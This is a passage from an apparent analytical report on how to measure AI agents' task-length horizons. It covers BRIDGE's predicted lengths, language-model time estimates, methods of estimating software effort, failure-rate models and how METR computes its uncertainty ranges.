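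BRIDGE's predictions for GDPval look badly wrong. Their most common range is 4 to 15 minutes, but OpenAI, which published the benchmark in 2025, put the average task at about seven hours of expert work. A few very long tasks can raise an average, but probably not by this much. The scoring may explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues had a language model grade the results without an expert's answer to compare them with, and a lenient grader makes tasks look easy. Agents may also be better at this kind of work than at software tasks of the same length. In either case, BRIDGE predicts a short human time because the tasks appear easy for AI systems.

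### Using predicted lengths to measure progress

Using these predicted lengths to measure AI progress is circular because BRIDGE derives them from agents' results. Length and success will therefore be related even where human time has nothing to do with difficulty. Expert estimates have this problem only if the expert has seen agents' results and lets them influence the estimate.

Uneven improvement in AI distorts BRIDGE's task lengths, but general improvement doesn't, because the model can account for it through higher ability estimates. If developers train their systems heavily on repairing public code, newer systems will solve those problems more often than their general ability would suggest. The fit will then lower the problems' difficulty, and BRIDGE will shorten their predicted times even though people need as long as before. As a result, the horizon will leave out part of the progress.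 The opposite error arises with tasks that people find easier than agents do. For example, BRIDGE would probably greatly overestimate how long people need to add the comments to METR's ten Python files.

The shape of the trend is partly assumed too. Liu and colleagues justify their straight line with METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. If ability and the logarithm of the horizon both rise steadily over time, a straight line must relate them. Using this line to convert ability into hours then turns any steady rise in ability into exponential growth. The good fit on METR's tasks is separate evidence for the line, but only for the lengths those tasks cover. Even within that range, the line is less reliable on the flat part of the curve that Nguyen and Fithian found, where we can't tell from a task's difficulty whether it takes a person 5 minutes or 25.

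BRIDGE does not assume how fast ability rises, so it does add evidence about the rate. It gives a doubling time of about six months, close to the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for the whole period since 2019. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 109 days on the older suite. The time horizon would take about 20 months to grow from 16 hours to a person-month of 167 hours at BRIDGE's rate, and about 10 months at METR's 89-day rate. BRIDGE supports the long-run trend but provides little evidence about the acceleration, because Liu and colleagues fitted a single rate to the whole period.

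The position of the newest systems is also uncertain. BRIDGE's data includes no results on METR's tasks for systems released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Only six systems have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified. None has results on both METR's tasks and either GDPval or MLE-bench, so those two benchmarks are linked to human time only through other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues deleted up to 70% of the results at random and found that the difficulty estimates barely changed, but random deletion doesn't test the effect of missing METR results for all the newest systems. The system they rank highest, Claude Opus 4.5, has results only on SWE-bench Verified, where most problems take less than an hour. BRIDGE estimates that system's horizon at about two hours, less than half of METR's estimate of 293 minutes.

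### Asking a language model for the time

A language model can estimate a task's length without data on how agents performed, even if no agent has solved the task. The best test so far is in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates with the recorded working time for 1,000 tickets (written requests for software changes) from open-source projects. Developers had also estimated each ticket in advance. The model's only input was the ticket's title and description.

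| Estimator | Correlation of ranks with actual time | Correlation of logarithms | Variation in log time explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten examples with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 | 23% |

Anthropic describes Claude as only slightly worse than the developers. That is fair for ranking tickets by length, but the developers' estimates explained about twice as much of the variation in the logarithm of length, which matters more for a time horizon. The developers had the advantage Jørgensen described, since they knew the code and had seen how long similar work took. They may also have adjusted the work to fit their estimates, which Claude could not do, so the real difference in skill may be smaller than it appears in the table. Giving Claude ten examples hardly helped, perhaps because so few examples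 rarely include a ticket much like the one being estimated.

Claude's estimates were consistent when Anthropic reworded the question, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the logarithms of the old and new estimates. This doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because a model can give nearly the same wrong answer every time.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.83, but against a weaker standard, the estimates of METR's own staff. GPT-5 read summaries of sessions in which staff had worked with Claude Code, a coding agent, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. In the 34 cases METR compared, the model's and the staff's estimates typically differed by a factor of two to three, and GPT-5's were mostly longer. Nobody had done the work without AI, so the correlation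 measures how closely the two sets of estimates tracked each other, not how accurate either set was. GPT-5 could also see the finished code, which reveals more about the work than a ticket does.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* bases its whole trend on four language models' estimates of how long a researcher would need to reach five different scores on each of 17 machine learning tasks. The estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author had also estimated times for three of the tasks before seeing the models' estimates, and these were about a third of the models' for the lowest score and an eighth for the highest. Adjusting all the times to match lowered the horizons three- to eightfold and lengthened the doubling time from 4.8 months to 5.7. This is a 19% change, whereas ErnestScribbler found changes of less than 10% when varying METR's human times. Since nobody has timed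 people on these tasks, the author's estimates could also be wrong.

The two studies also point to opposite errors. On the tickets, Claude's estimates were too long for short tasks and too short for long ones, which would make horizons appear to grow more slowly than they do. In the machine learning study, if its author is right, the models overestimated the hardest goals most, which makes progress look too fast. A forecaster therefore can't apply the same correction to all language models' estimates.

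Random errors matter too. METR suspects that noise in its human times already inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models by flattening their success curves near the longest tasks. It roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Replacing timed attempts with guesses that are typically off by a factor of two or three would probably inflate the horizons further.

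Language models are more useful as an additional opinion on tasks that METR has to estimate anyway. Suppose an expert is typically off by a factor of two and a language model by a factor of three, and their errors are independent. Averaging the logarithms of their estimates, with almost three quarters of the weight on the expert, reduces the typical error to a factor of 1.8. METR could check whether the errors are independent by collecting both estimates for private tasks that people have already completed, without showing either estimator the recorded times.

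## Breaking a long task into parts

People have completed many of METR's tasks that take an hour or less, but few that take a week. An estimator could therefore split a week-long task into short pieces, estimate each piece and add up the estimates. Software companies call this bottom-up estimation. In the alternative, top-down estimation, the estimator compares the whole job with finished ones and may then divide the total among activities.

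### Experiments with whole and divided tasks

In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) had advanced programming students estimate their own working time for whole projects and for each subtask. Jørgensen's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2004) reports that estimating by subtask improved accuracy in one experiment but not in another. The students were also far too confident. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the ranges they had given, and dividing the project into subtasks did not correct this.

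Jørgensen's own study used professionals. Seven teams at a large consultancy each estimated two of the company's projects, one bottom-up and the other top-down:

| Project | Actual effort | Bottom-up estimates | Average error | Top-down estimates | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,340 hours | 1,054 to 1,920 hours | 23% | 540 to 2,200 hours | 45% |
| B | 766 hours | 760 to 1,168 hours | 31% | 860 to 1,600 hours | 55% |

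The bottom-up estimates were more accurate on both projects, but the study produced only 14 estimates and gave teams 90 minutes for a bottom-up discussion and only 60 for a top-down one. For project A, the two methods had almost the same average estimate, about 1,410 hours, so they differed mainly in how much the estimates varied. Top-down estimates were accurate only when a team remembered a very similar project. Jørgensen therefore recommends working bottom-up unless the estimators have such a project to compare with. METR's experts rarely have one, because METR has timed people on so few long tasks. However, Moløkken had earlier found that professionals who worked bottom-up were more overoptimistic than those who worked top-down.

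Psychologists have studied a milder version, in which people list the steps of a task before predicting its total time. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004) tried this with holiday shopping, getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing food. People who listed the steps gave longer estimates, and in the formatting and food experiments their estimates were also less biased. The effect was larger for tasks with more components. *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* (Moher, 2012) suggests that people otherwise predict from an incomplete idea of the steps. But Huang (2021) had online workers break down a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy.

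Darryl Forsyth and Christopher Burt (2008) had people allocate time either to a whole task or to each of its subtasks. In all three experiments, the subtask allocations added up to more than the allocation for the whole task. The difference remained when people marked their answers on a line instead of giving round numbers, so rounding up the time for each subtask does not fully explain it.

A higher total is more accurate only if the estimate for the whole task was too low. In Jørgensen's study, 10 of the 14 estimates were already too high, perhaps because both projects were smaller than the company's usual ones. An expert who tends to overestimate a task might be less accurate after dividing it.

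### The parts nobody lists

A bottom-up estimate includes only the work that someone thought of. Jones notes in *Estimating Software Costs* that software plans are usually organised by phase, and that integration (joining the parts into a working whole), quality assurance and technical writing are not usually phases. Together they can take more than 25% of a project's effort. An estimate that omits a quarter of the total effort but is otherwise correct leads to a 33% overrun, which happens to be about the average that Moløkken and Jørgensen found in industry surveys.

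Integration is easy to forget because it doesn't belong to any single part. One programmer may store dates as text while another expects numbers, and both parts will pass their own tests but fail when combined. Brooks recommended setting aside half of a project's schedule for testing, and half of that for testing the assembled system. Few of the projects he examined had planned to spend half their time on testing, but most ended up doing so.

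Rework is even harder to list, since nobody knows in advance which finished part will need changing. It also becomes more likely as the number of parts grows, because any two parts might not fit together. Five parts form ten pairs, and ten parts form 45. If each pair has a one-in-five chance of a mismatch that takes four hours to repair, an estimator should add 8 hours for five parts and 36 hours for ten. Most pairs in a well-designed program don't interact, so the real increase is smaller, but an estimate based on a finer breakdown can still leave out more of the work.

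Top-down estimates avoid this problem because they start from the recorded effort of finished projects, which includes integration and rework. METR's tasks don't need a user manual or a customer's approval, so experts who add up the parts of a task have fewer parts to overlook than a project manager does. But they still have to include time for assembling the solution and going back over earlier steps.

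### Adding up skewed times

Even a complete list of parts can give too low a total. Suppose a task has five parts, each with a median of 8 hours, so that half of all attempts at a part take longer than that. Their times are lognormal with a spread of 0.7, meaning that a part running one standard deviation late takes about twice its median (e^0.7 ≈ 2), and one running equally early takes about half. The medians add up to 40 hours. But running late costs 8 extra hours, while running early saves only 4, so the average time for each part is higher than its median:

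8 · e^(0.7²/2) ≈ 10.2 hours

The expected total is therefore about 51 hours. This figure doesn't depend on how the parts are related, but the rest of the distribution does:

| | Parts independent | Parts run late together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the medians | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Expected total | 51 hours | 51 hours |
| Median total | 48 hours | 40 hours |
| 90th percentile of the total | 75 hours | 98 hours |

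If the parts are independent, one that takes 20 hours is usually offset by others that go well, so the total exceeds 75 hours only one time in ten. The parts offset each other less if the same cause delays them all, for example if the programmer misunderstood the specification or chose an unsuitable library. Real tasks fall between these two cases. An estimator who allows 75 hours has assumed that delays in the parts are independent, which is unlikely when one person does all five.

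Splitting a task into more parts doesn't help someone who estimates the total by adding the medians. If five independent parts have medians that add up to 40 hours, there is about a 30% chance that the work takes 40 hours or less. With 20 parts that have a median of 2 hours each and the same spread, the chance is only about 10%. The mean total is 51 hours in both cases, and the actual total is more likely to be close to the mean when there are more parts.

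This affects METR if its experts build their estimates from parts. A human time is a geometric mean, which for lognormal times equals the median. Adding the human times of the five parts gives 40 hours, but the geometric mean for the whole task would be about 48 hours if the parts are independent and 40 if they run late together. Adding therefore underestimates the task by up to about 17%. If the list also leaves out a quarter of the work, the true length could be 64 hours, 1.6 times the estimate. If an agent's horizon doubles every four months, that gap equals nearly three months of progress.

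### Brooks on dividing the work among people

Adding up the parts gives the effort for one person. Companies often want to know how soon several people could finish, and Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that dividing person-months by the number of people gives the wrong answer. People and months are interchangeable only for work like picking cotton, where workers needn't talk to each other. Some jobs can't be divided at all. Most programming can be divided, but each person must learn about the project, and people whose parts interact have to coordinate. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n people make n(n − 1)/2 pairs that must coordinate, so four people have six times as many pairs as two.

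Suppose a project would take one person 2,000 hours, about a year, and that each pair of colleagues costs both of them 20 hours of discussion over the project. Each of n people then works 2,000/n + 20(n − 1) hours:

| People | Working time until the project is finished | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 5 | 480 hours | 2,400 hours |
| 10 | 380 hours | 3,800 hours |
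| 20 | 480 hours | 9,600 hours |

Twenty people take as long as five and use four times the effort. The 20-hour figure is invented, and a good design reduces the actual hours by letting most people ignore most of the others' work.

In his warning about late projects, Brooks also accounts for training time. In his example, three people have four months to do twelve person-months of work. After two months they have done only three person-months, so nine remain, and the manager adds two newcomers. If one of the original three spends a month training them, only two people make progress that month. Seven person-months then remain, with five people and one month left. The work must also be redivided among five people, which wastes some of what they have done and lengthens the testing. Brooks concluded that the project would finish as late as if nobody had joined.

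### Is a month-long project one task?

METR needs a rule on divisible work because anyone could otherwise create a long task by combining short ones. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It treats a search for particular facts in ten million words the same way, since many people could each read part of the text.

An agent that solves each problem 99% of the time gets about 990 of the thousand right. But if the whole set counted as one task that required every answer to be right, the same agent would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, and the set would look extremely difficult even though none of its problems is.

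METR's rule excludes work that can be split trivially, but most large software projects can be split with some effort. Cotra argues that splitting becomes easier as tasks get longer. Several people couldn't sensibly share the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game that takes a day has distinct parts, but whoever writes the game logic will keep needing details of the graphics. An online shop that would take one person a month is easier to divide, since one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory page. Cotra suspects that most projects of many person-months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. A mathematician's year of work on one conjecture might be an exception.

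In the extreme version of this argument, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage and assign the work, and the others would complete the parts and keep good records. Working in teams could bring the forecast date for 2,000-hour projects forward by about a year and a half, because going from 80 to 2,000 hours takes 4.6 doublings at four months each.

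Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on large projects benefit from understanding the whole in ways that task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might itself take two months, in which case an agent limited to 80-hour tasks could not do the hardest part of the project. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than people would, so they may be able to divide projects that human teams could not.

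Some evidence supports the optimistic view when the result is easy to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes agents completing software projects that would take people months to years. Its author tentatively put the 50% horizon for a class of such tasks at between a month and several years as of March 2026, when METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. These were demonstrations, not a random sample of projects, and a thorough set of tests does much to keep the parts consistent. They therefore provide little evidence about projects where nobody has written down what the finished program should do.

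### Using a team's time as the length

If long projects can be split into parts, the hours one person needs may be the wrong measure of their length. Cotra reports a proposal by a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, to use the calendar time a large team would need. The two measures are nearly the same for the short tasks METR has mostly used, but they could diverge quickly for tasks longer than a day or two. The Redwood Research post proposes a related measure, the smallest T such that an unlimited supply of people could finish the project if each worked on it for only T hours. T is one hour for a thousand one-hour problems, but much longer for debugging a complex system if newcomers can't pick up where others stopped.

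Cotra expects that if team time is the better measure of difficulty, horizons in solo time will start to grow faster than exponentially. The coordination example shows how this could happen. A project that would take one person 2,000 hours takes a team of the best size 380 hours, and one that would take 8,000 hours alone takes 780. Team time roughly doubles when solo time quadruples, so if agents' horizons in team time kept doubling every four months, their horizons in solo time would double every two months.

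That result assumes that each pair needs the same 20 hours however large the project is. If meetings and messages instead take a fixed share of every week, there is a largest useful team, and its calendar time is proportional to the time one person would need, so the two horizons double at the same rate. Brooks's argument doesn't establish which assumption is closer to the truth, and measuring it would mean paying whole teams to repeat projects that individuals have done. A team's time would also vary with its manager and its design, so METR would spend more and still have an uncertain estimate.

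### A constant rate of failure

Cotra's argument concerns how people could divide a long task. An agent working alone has to get through all its parts in turn, which suggests a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, however far it has come. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

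p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Like a radioactive atom, the agent has a half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would follow if a task consists of many steps, each with a small independent chance of ruining the whole.

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h · log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of under two minutes. For the invented agent with a 128-minute horizon from the start of this report, Ord's formula gives a 96% success rate on 8-minute tasks, 72% on one-hour tasks and 7% on eight-hour tasks. METR's curve gave 92%, 66% and 24%, so the two differ mainly on long tasks.

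The measured ratios are lower than 0.32. Ord took the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from METR's original study, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's figures for the other two models when GPT-5 came out:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

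Ord considered a ratio of 0.25 close enough, given how noisy the measurements were. But 0.25 is at the top of the range Kwa and colleagues found across models, so noise in a single measurement can't explain the gap.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. The new formula is p = 2^(−(t/h)^k), where k = 1 gives the old one and a lower k means the failure rate falls as the task proceeds. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was 0.37 for METR's human participants. An agent that had worked for several hours without failing would therefore be less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

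However, Ord had already noted in 2025 that the same pattern can arise without any such change. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent, the other half have a half-life of eight hours, and the rate of failure is constant within each task. The agent's overall success rate falls to 80% at 37 minutes and to 50% at 2.4 hours, a ratio of 0.26. On longer tasks, most of the remaining successes come from the easier kind, so failure seems to slow down. So we can't tell from the ratio whether an agent becomes more reliable as it works or METR's tasks differ in difficulty.

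Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves this for METR's success curves in general and proposes a better test that uses repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, because squaring 2^(−t/h) is the same as doubling t. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulty doesn't change with length. For the strongest models on METR's newer suite, two successes on a task were typically as likely as one success on a task only about 1.4 times as long. The chance of failure thus seems to rise faster with task length than a constant rate predicts, which is the opposite of Ord's revised view.

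The evidence for this reversal depends on how the human times were obtained. Nine of the ten strongest models differed significantly from a constant rate in this direction across all the tasks in the newer suite, but none did on the tasks with measured human times. Zhao also has to assume that a long task behaves like a short one continued, and METR never tests an agent on the same task at two lengths. If that assumption is wrong, the result may only mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. Zhao's safest finding is that METR's data provide no evidence that agents become more reliable as a task goes on.

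*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varies the length of the same kinds of task across 10,664 runs. A constant rate of failure per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. The kind of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model did. Ord's first formula therefore describes some controlled tasks reasonably well, but it isn't safe for converting a 50% horizon into a 99% one for real work.

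### Agents that recover from mistakes

Ord took the constant rate as a sign that agents are bad at recovering from errors. Newer agents recover better than older ones. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of agents' runs and found that GPT-4 often repeated an action that had failed, while a later model was much more likely to try something else.

But recovery doesn't have to change the shape of the curve. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake in each hour of human time, so it completes eight-hour tasks 43% of the time. If it notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, its effective failure rate falls to 2% an hour and its success rate rises to 85%. Its half-life increases from about 6.6 hours to 34, but the ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons remains 0.32. The ratio changes only if the agent gets better or worse at catching mistakes as the task goes on, for instance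 because later work hides early mistakes. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence for or against recovery.

METR's human participants also did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. They may have been good at fixing mistakes, or the curve may mix strong and weak participants, just as the agents' curves mix easy and hard tasks.

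Dividing a project makes recovery easier if each part has its own test. An agent with a half-life of eight hours would complete a 40-hour project in a single attempt only 3% of the time. If the project consists of five independent eight-hour parts, and the agent can test each part and restart it after a failure, it needs an average of two attempts per part and should eventually finish all five. A forecaster who looked only at the 40-hour success rate would greatly underestimate what this agent could deliver.

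The calculation assumes that a failed part might succeed next time, which is often untrue. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If each of the five parts had a one-in-three chance of being a task the agent always fails, the agent could finish the project only 13% of the time, however often it retried. Someone would have to divide the impossible parts further or find another way to do them, and the completed parts would still have to work together.

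## Stating the uncertainty of a measured length

An expert who estimates a week-long task usually reports a single number, such as 40 hours. This could be the most likely effort, the median, the average over many repetitions, or a safe figure that the work should rarely exceed. The first three would be the same if task times were symmetrical, but they are skewed. For lognormal times with a median of 40 hours and a spread of 0.7, the possible answers are:

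| What the expert means | Number reported |
|---|---|
| Most likely effort | 25 hours |
| Median | 40 hours |
| Average | 51 hours |
| Enough in 80% of cases | 72 hours |
| Enough in 90% of cases | 98 hours |

Five colleagues could agree completely about a task and still give estimates that differ by a factor of four, because they mean different things by "estimate". Stein Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006) reviewed textbooks and research papers on software estimation and found that they often used the term without making its meaning clear. The same confusion can arise within one project, for example if developers report the most likely effort for each part and their manager treats the numbers as averages.

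METR needs the median, because its human times are geometric means. An expert who gives the most likely time instead would rate the example task at 25 hours. A horizon that depended entirely on such tasks would be too short by a factor of 1.6, which is nearly three months of progress if horizons double every four months. The most likely time is 9% below the median when the spread is 0.3 and 39% below when it is 0.7, so if experts are less sure about longer tasks, this misunderstanding would make horizons appear to grow more slowly than they do. METR could prevent it by asking experts for the time within which half of the qualified people who can do the task would finish.

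### Three-point estimates

The US Navy introduced the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT) in 1958 to plan the development of its Polaris missile. For each activity, the estimator gives an optimistic value a, a most likely value m and a pessimistic value b. The planner then calculates

expected value = (a + 4m + b)/6

standard deviation = (b − a)/6

If the optimistic, most likely and pessimistic estimates are 20, 40 and 120 hours, the expected effort is 50 hours and the standard deviation is about 17. Considering the bad case raises the estimate from 40 hours to 50. To get a range for a whole project, the planner adds up the expected values and, separately, the squares of the standard deviations. Sixteen of these activities would take 800 hours, with a 90% range of about 690 to 910.

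That range is narrow because dividing by six treats a and b as almost the most extreme values possible, each about three standard deviations from the middle. If the range from 20 to 120 hours contains only 60% of outcomes, and the outcomes follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 59 hours and the project's 90% range is about 410 to 1,190 hours. The calculation also assumes that delays in the activities are independent, and it includes no time for activities nobody listed.

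Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004), in *Better Sure than Safe?*, noted that a standard PERT textbook assumed people could give reliable minimum and maximum values, and tested whether software developers could do so.

### How often "90% sure" ranges contain the outcome

Jørgensen and colleagues looked at more than 100 projects in six companies. About 30% of the projects had ranges for individual activities, but only three of these had also recorded the actual effort for the same activities. On those three, the actual effort was supposed to be very unlikely to fall outside the developers' minimum and maximum values, but it fell within them for only 33%, 44% and 21% of the activities. The estimates of total effort were within 15% on all three projects, so a manager who checked only the totals wouldn't have noticed a problem.

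Students in 13 course projects gave 90% ranges that contained the actual effort 62% of the time on average. They may have done better than the professionals because their course had taught them about overconfidence and nobody expected them to be precise.

Wide ranges were no more likely than narrow ones to contain the outcome. In one company's projects, the average width of the ranges was about a third of the estimate, but it needed to be three times the estimate to include 90% of the outcomes.

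Jørgensen and colleagues also asked 20 professionals to estimate a finished project that had taken about 2,400 hours. Only two of their 90% ranges included that figure, both from managers who dealt with contracts and customers. One developer's range was 110 to 400 hours. The developers had divided the work in more detail, which probably made them more confident without making their task lists complete. All 20 ranges concerned the same project, so they are much weaker evidence than ranges for 20 separate projects would be.

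People also seem to pay little attention to the confidence level. Jørgensen and colleagues divided 105 students into groups and asked each group to estimate a programming task with a range at either 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% confidence. The typical width was 0.8 times the estimate at 50% and 0.7 times at each of the other levels. If 0.8 was right for 50%, a bell curve would require a width of 3.1 times the estimate for 99%. Jørgensen reported in *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* that software professionals tend to ignore the confidence level too.

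Some developers have a reason to give narrow ranges. One told the researchers that a very wide range would look like "a total lack of competence". To see whether managers really think this way, Jørgensen and colleagues showed 37 professionals with management experience the records of two invented developers. Both had given the same most likely values for five tasks and said they were 90% sure of their ranges:

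| Actual effort | First developer's range | Second developer's range |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 to 6 | 1 to 10 |
| 5 | 8 to 12 | 2 to 20 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 0.5 to 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 3 |
| 15 | 8 to 15 | 5 to 30 |

The first developer's ranges contained three of the five outcomes, and the second's contained four. 35 of the 37 professionals preferred the first developer's estimates, even though more of them thought the second developer knew more about the uncertainty than thought the first did.

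### Getting better ranges

Training helps a little. After Connolly and Dean's overconfident students were trained in setting the minimum and maximum, their 98% ranges contained about 70% of outcomes, up from 60%. Feedback also helps, but slowly. In another experiment, professionals gave 90% ranges for 30 tasks and learned the result after each one. Their ranges contained 64% of the first ten outcomes and 81% of the last ten.

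A manager can name a fixed range, such as half to double the most likely effort, and ask how likely the outcome is to fall inside it. This seems to work better than asking for a minimum and a maximum. Jørgensen and colleagues report that it removed the overconfidence in one experiment, though they wanted to see it tested in more realistic conditions. METR could ask its experts how likely a task is to take more than twice as long as they estimated. But METR's experts rarely learn how long a person would have needed for a long task, whereas weather forecasters, who judge uncertainty well, make many similar predictions and soon learn the results.

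### The cone of uncertainty

A company with records of past projects can base its ranges on those records instead of on judgement. The ranges would presumably also narrow as a project advances, and Boehm's 1981 book has a well-known chart of this, later called the cone of uncertainty. In the chart, an estimate made before anyone has decided what a program should do may be too high or too low by a factor of four. The factor falls to about 1.5 when the requirements are complete and to 1.25 after the main design. Boehm chose these factors by judgement and meant them to hold about 80% of the time.

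NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory published a similar rule in 1990, with a factor of 2 after the requirements specification, 1.4 after the preliminary design and 1.05 after system testing. Jørgensen and colleagues thought even this simple rule would have captured more outcomes than the ranges in their studies, but they advised each organisation to derive factors from its own projects.

Todd Little (2006) tested the cone of uncertainty on more than 100 projects at Landmark Graphics, a company that made software for the oil industry. He found that the uncertainty, as a share of the time remaining, stayed about the same throughout a project. If a project is estimated to take 12 months, and the remaining time could always be half or twice the estimate, the total at the start could be anywhere from 6 to 24 months. After ten months, with an estimated two to go, the total is between 11 and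 14 months. The range has narrowed only because most of the work is done, and the team is no better at predicting how long the rest will take.

Little's data came from one company and measured calendar time, so effort might behave differently. Steve McConnell, a writer on software estimation, also stressed that the cone shows the best accuracy a team can achieve, and that it narrows only if the team makes decisions that remove uncertainty. But Little's result is still a reason for caution with partly completed test tasks. If someone stops after eight hours on a task rated at 40, METR knows the task takes more than eight hours, but the estimate of 32 more hours may be as uncertain as before.

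### A few extreme overruns

Even a range that fits most projects can be badly wrong about the rest. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier (2011) examined 1,471 large IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. About one project in six was an extreme case, with an average overrun of 200%. These figures imply that the other projects came in about 8% under budget on average, so a company that had seen only those might conclude that it was good at estimating.

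Extreme overruns probably affect METR's human times less, because a single person doing a fixed task has no disputes with suppliers and no customer who changes the requirements. The geometric mean also limits the effect of a very slow attempt. However, METR would seldom record such an attempt because of its eight-hour limit and its exclusion of failures. Its data therefore can't show how common very slow attempts are, which an employer setting a budget would need to know.

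### A score that rewards low estimates

Researchers have usually scored estimates by relative error, as Kemerer did. This is the gap between estimated and actual effort, divided by the actual effort. A low estimate can't have an error above 100% on this measure, so a model that predicted zero hours for every project in Kemerer's test would have scored better than three of the four models as published.

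The effect is easy to see with two tasks that look identical in advance, one of which takes 10 hours and the other 40. The estimator can't tell them apart and has to give the same estimate for both:

| Estimate for each task | Error on the 10-hour task | Error on the 40-hour task | Average relative error | Average balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0% | 75% | 38% | 150% |
| 20 hours | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
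| 25 hours | 150% | 38% | 94% | 105% |
| 40 hours | 300% | 0% | 150% | 150% |

Estimating 10 hours for each task gives the lowest relative error, but it would budget only 20 hours for 50 hours of work. Tron Foss and colleagues (2003) found the same problem in simulations. They generated projects from a known formula and compared it with wrong ones. A formula that estimated too low often had a lower average relative error than the true one.

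The last column uses the balanced relative error, which Jørgensen and colleagues preferred. It divides the difference between the estimate and the actual effort by the smaller of the two, so an estimate three times too high counts the same as one three times too low. By this measure, the best estimate is 20 hours, the geometric mean.

Statisticians score ranges and probabilities with proper scoring rules, under which forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. One rule for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and a lower score is better. Extending one end by an hour always adds one point, but it removes up to 20 points if the outcome lies beyond that end. Forecasters therefore improve their expected score by extending each end until the chance of an outcome beyond it falls to 5%.

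On the five tasks above, the first developer's ranges have a total width of 18.5 and miss by a total of 5, for a score of 118.5. The second developer's ranges have a total width of 59 and miss by a total of 1, for a score of 79. The second developer, whom almost all the managers rejected, has the better (lower) score. Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, recommends making ranges as informative as possible subject to calibration, which means choosing the narrowest ranges among those that contain the outcome as often as claimed.

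Nguyen and Fithian also used proper scoring rules when they compared success curves. They tested how well the curves predict agents' successes, not whether METR's published ranges contain the true horizon. Nobody can observe the true horizon, so there is no outcome to compare a range against.

### How METR calculates its ranges

METR calculates its ranges by resampling, so they don't depend on anyone's sense of how sure they are. A program draws families of related tasks at random from the task suite, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family in the same way, and finally attempts at each task. It fits the success curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. After many repetitions, METR publishes the middle 95% of the recorded horizons as the range. METR runs roughly 300,000 curve fits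 to reproduce its results, mostly for this purpose.

Resampling only the attempts would show how much the horizon depends on an agent's luck with these particular tasks. Resampling the families as well shows how much it depends on METR's choice of tasks, which matters more because an agent that can solve one task in a family can often solve the others.

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 allows a rough test of its 95% ranges. METR lists old and new horizons for seven models, and six of the new figures are inside the old ranges. The seventh, for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, is 3.6 minutes, just below a range of 4.0 to 16.1. One miss in seven is not unusual, but the test was easy, because the old ranges are supposed to allow for a completely new set of tasks and most of the new suite came from the old one.

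### Too few long tasks

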